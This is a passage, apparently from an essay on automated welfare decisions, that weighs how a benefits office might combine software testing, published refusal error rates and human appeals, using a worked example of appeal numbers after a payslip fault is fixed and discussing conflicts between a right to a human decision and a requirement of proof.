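| Short list of grave decisions | A human decision before the refusal | The legislature | Minor decisions with serious effects | It is a narrow form of the right |

The benefits office could use most of these together. It could test the software before use, publish the error rate for refusals, defer cases where the file gives no reason for a late form, and send appeals to officials. Huq may be right that software spares welfare recipients some of the stigma, so a claimant who finds officials intimidating could still explain her illness to a machine, and an official could then decide.

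Combining appeals with repairs to the system changes what each achieves. Suppose the office fixes the payslip fault, which leaves 3,000 wrong refusals, and people appeal at the same rates as before. Officials now receive 300 appeals against wrong refusals and 1,000 against right ones. They correct 180 mistakes and make 60 new ones, so the net gain from appeals falls from 240 to 120, while the work falls only from 3,000 hours to 2,600. Appeals may still be worth paying for, because they may be how the office learned of the fault. Before the repair, about 200 of the 1,500 appeals would have come from people paid every four weeks, all with the same complaint.

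A law cannot both ban machine refusals and give people a positive right to a machine's decision. It can combine that right with an opt-out, because each claimant then chooses. Green's requirement of proof can also conflict with the right to a human decision. If trials show that officials make the results worse, his approach would remove them from the decision, while a right based on reciprocity would keep them there. A statute that contains both rules has to state which one prevails for which decisions. Otherwise, an office that has the trial results will probably follow whichever rule costs less.
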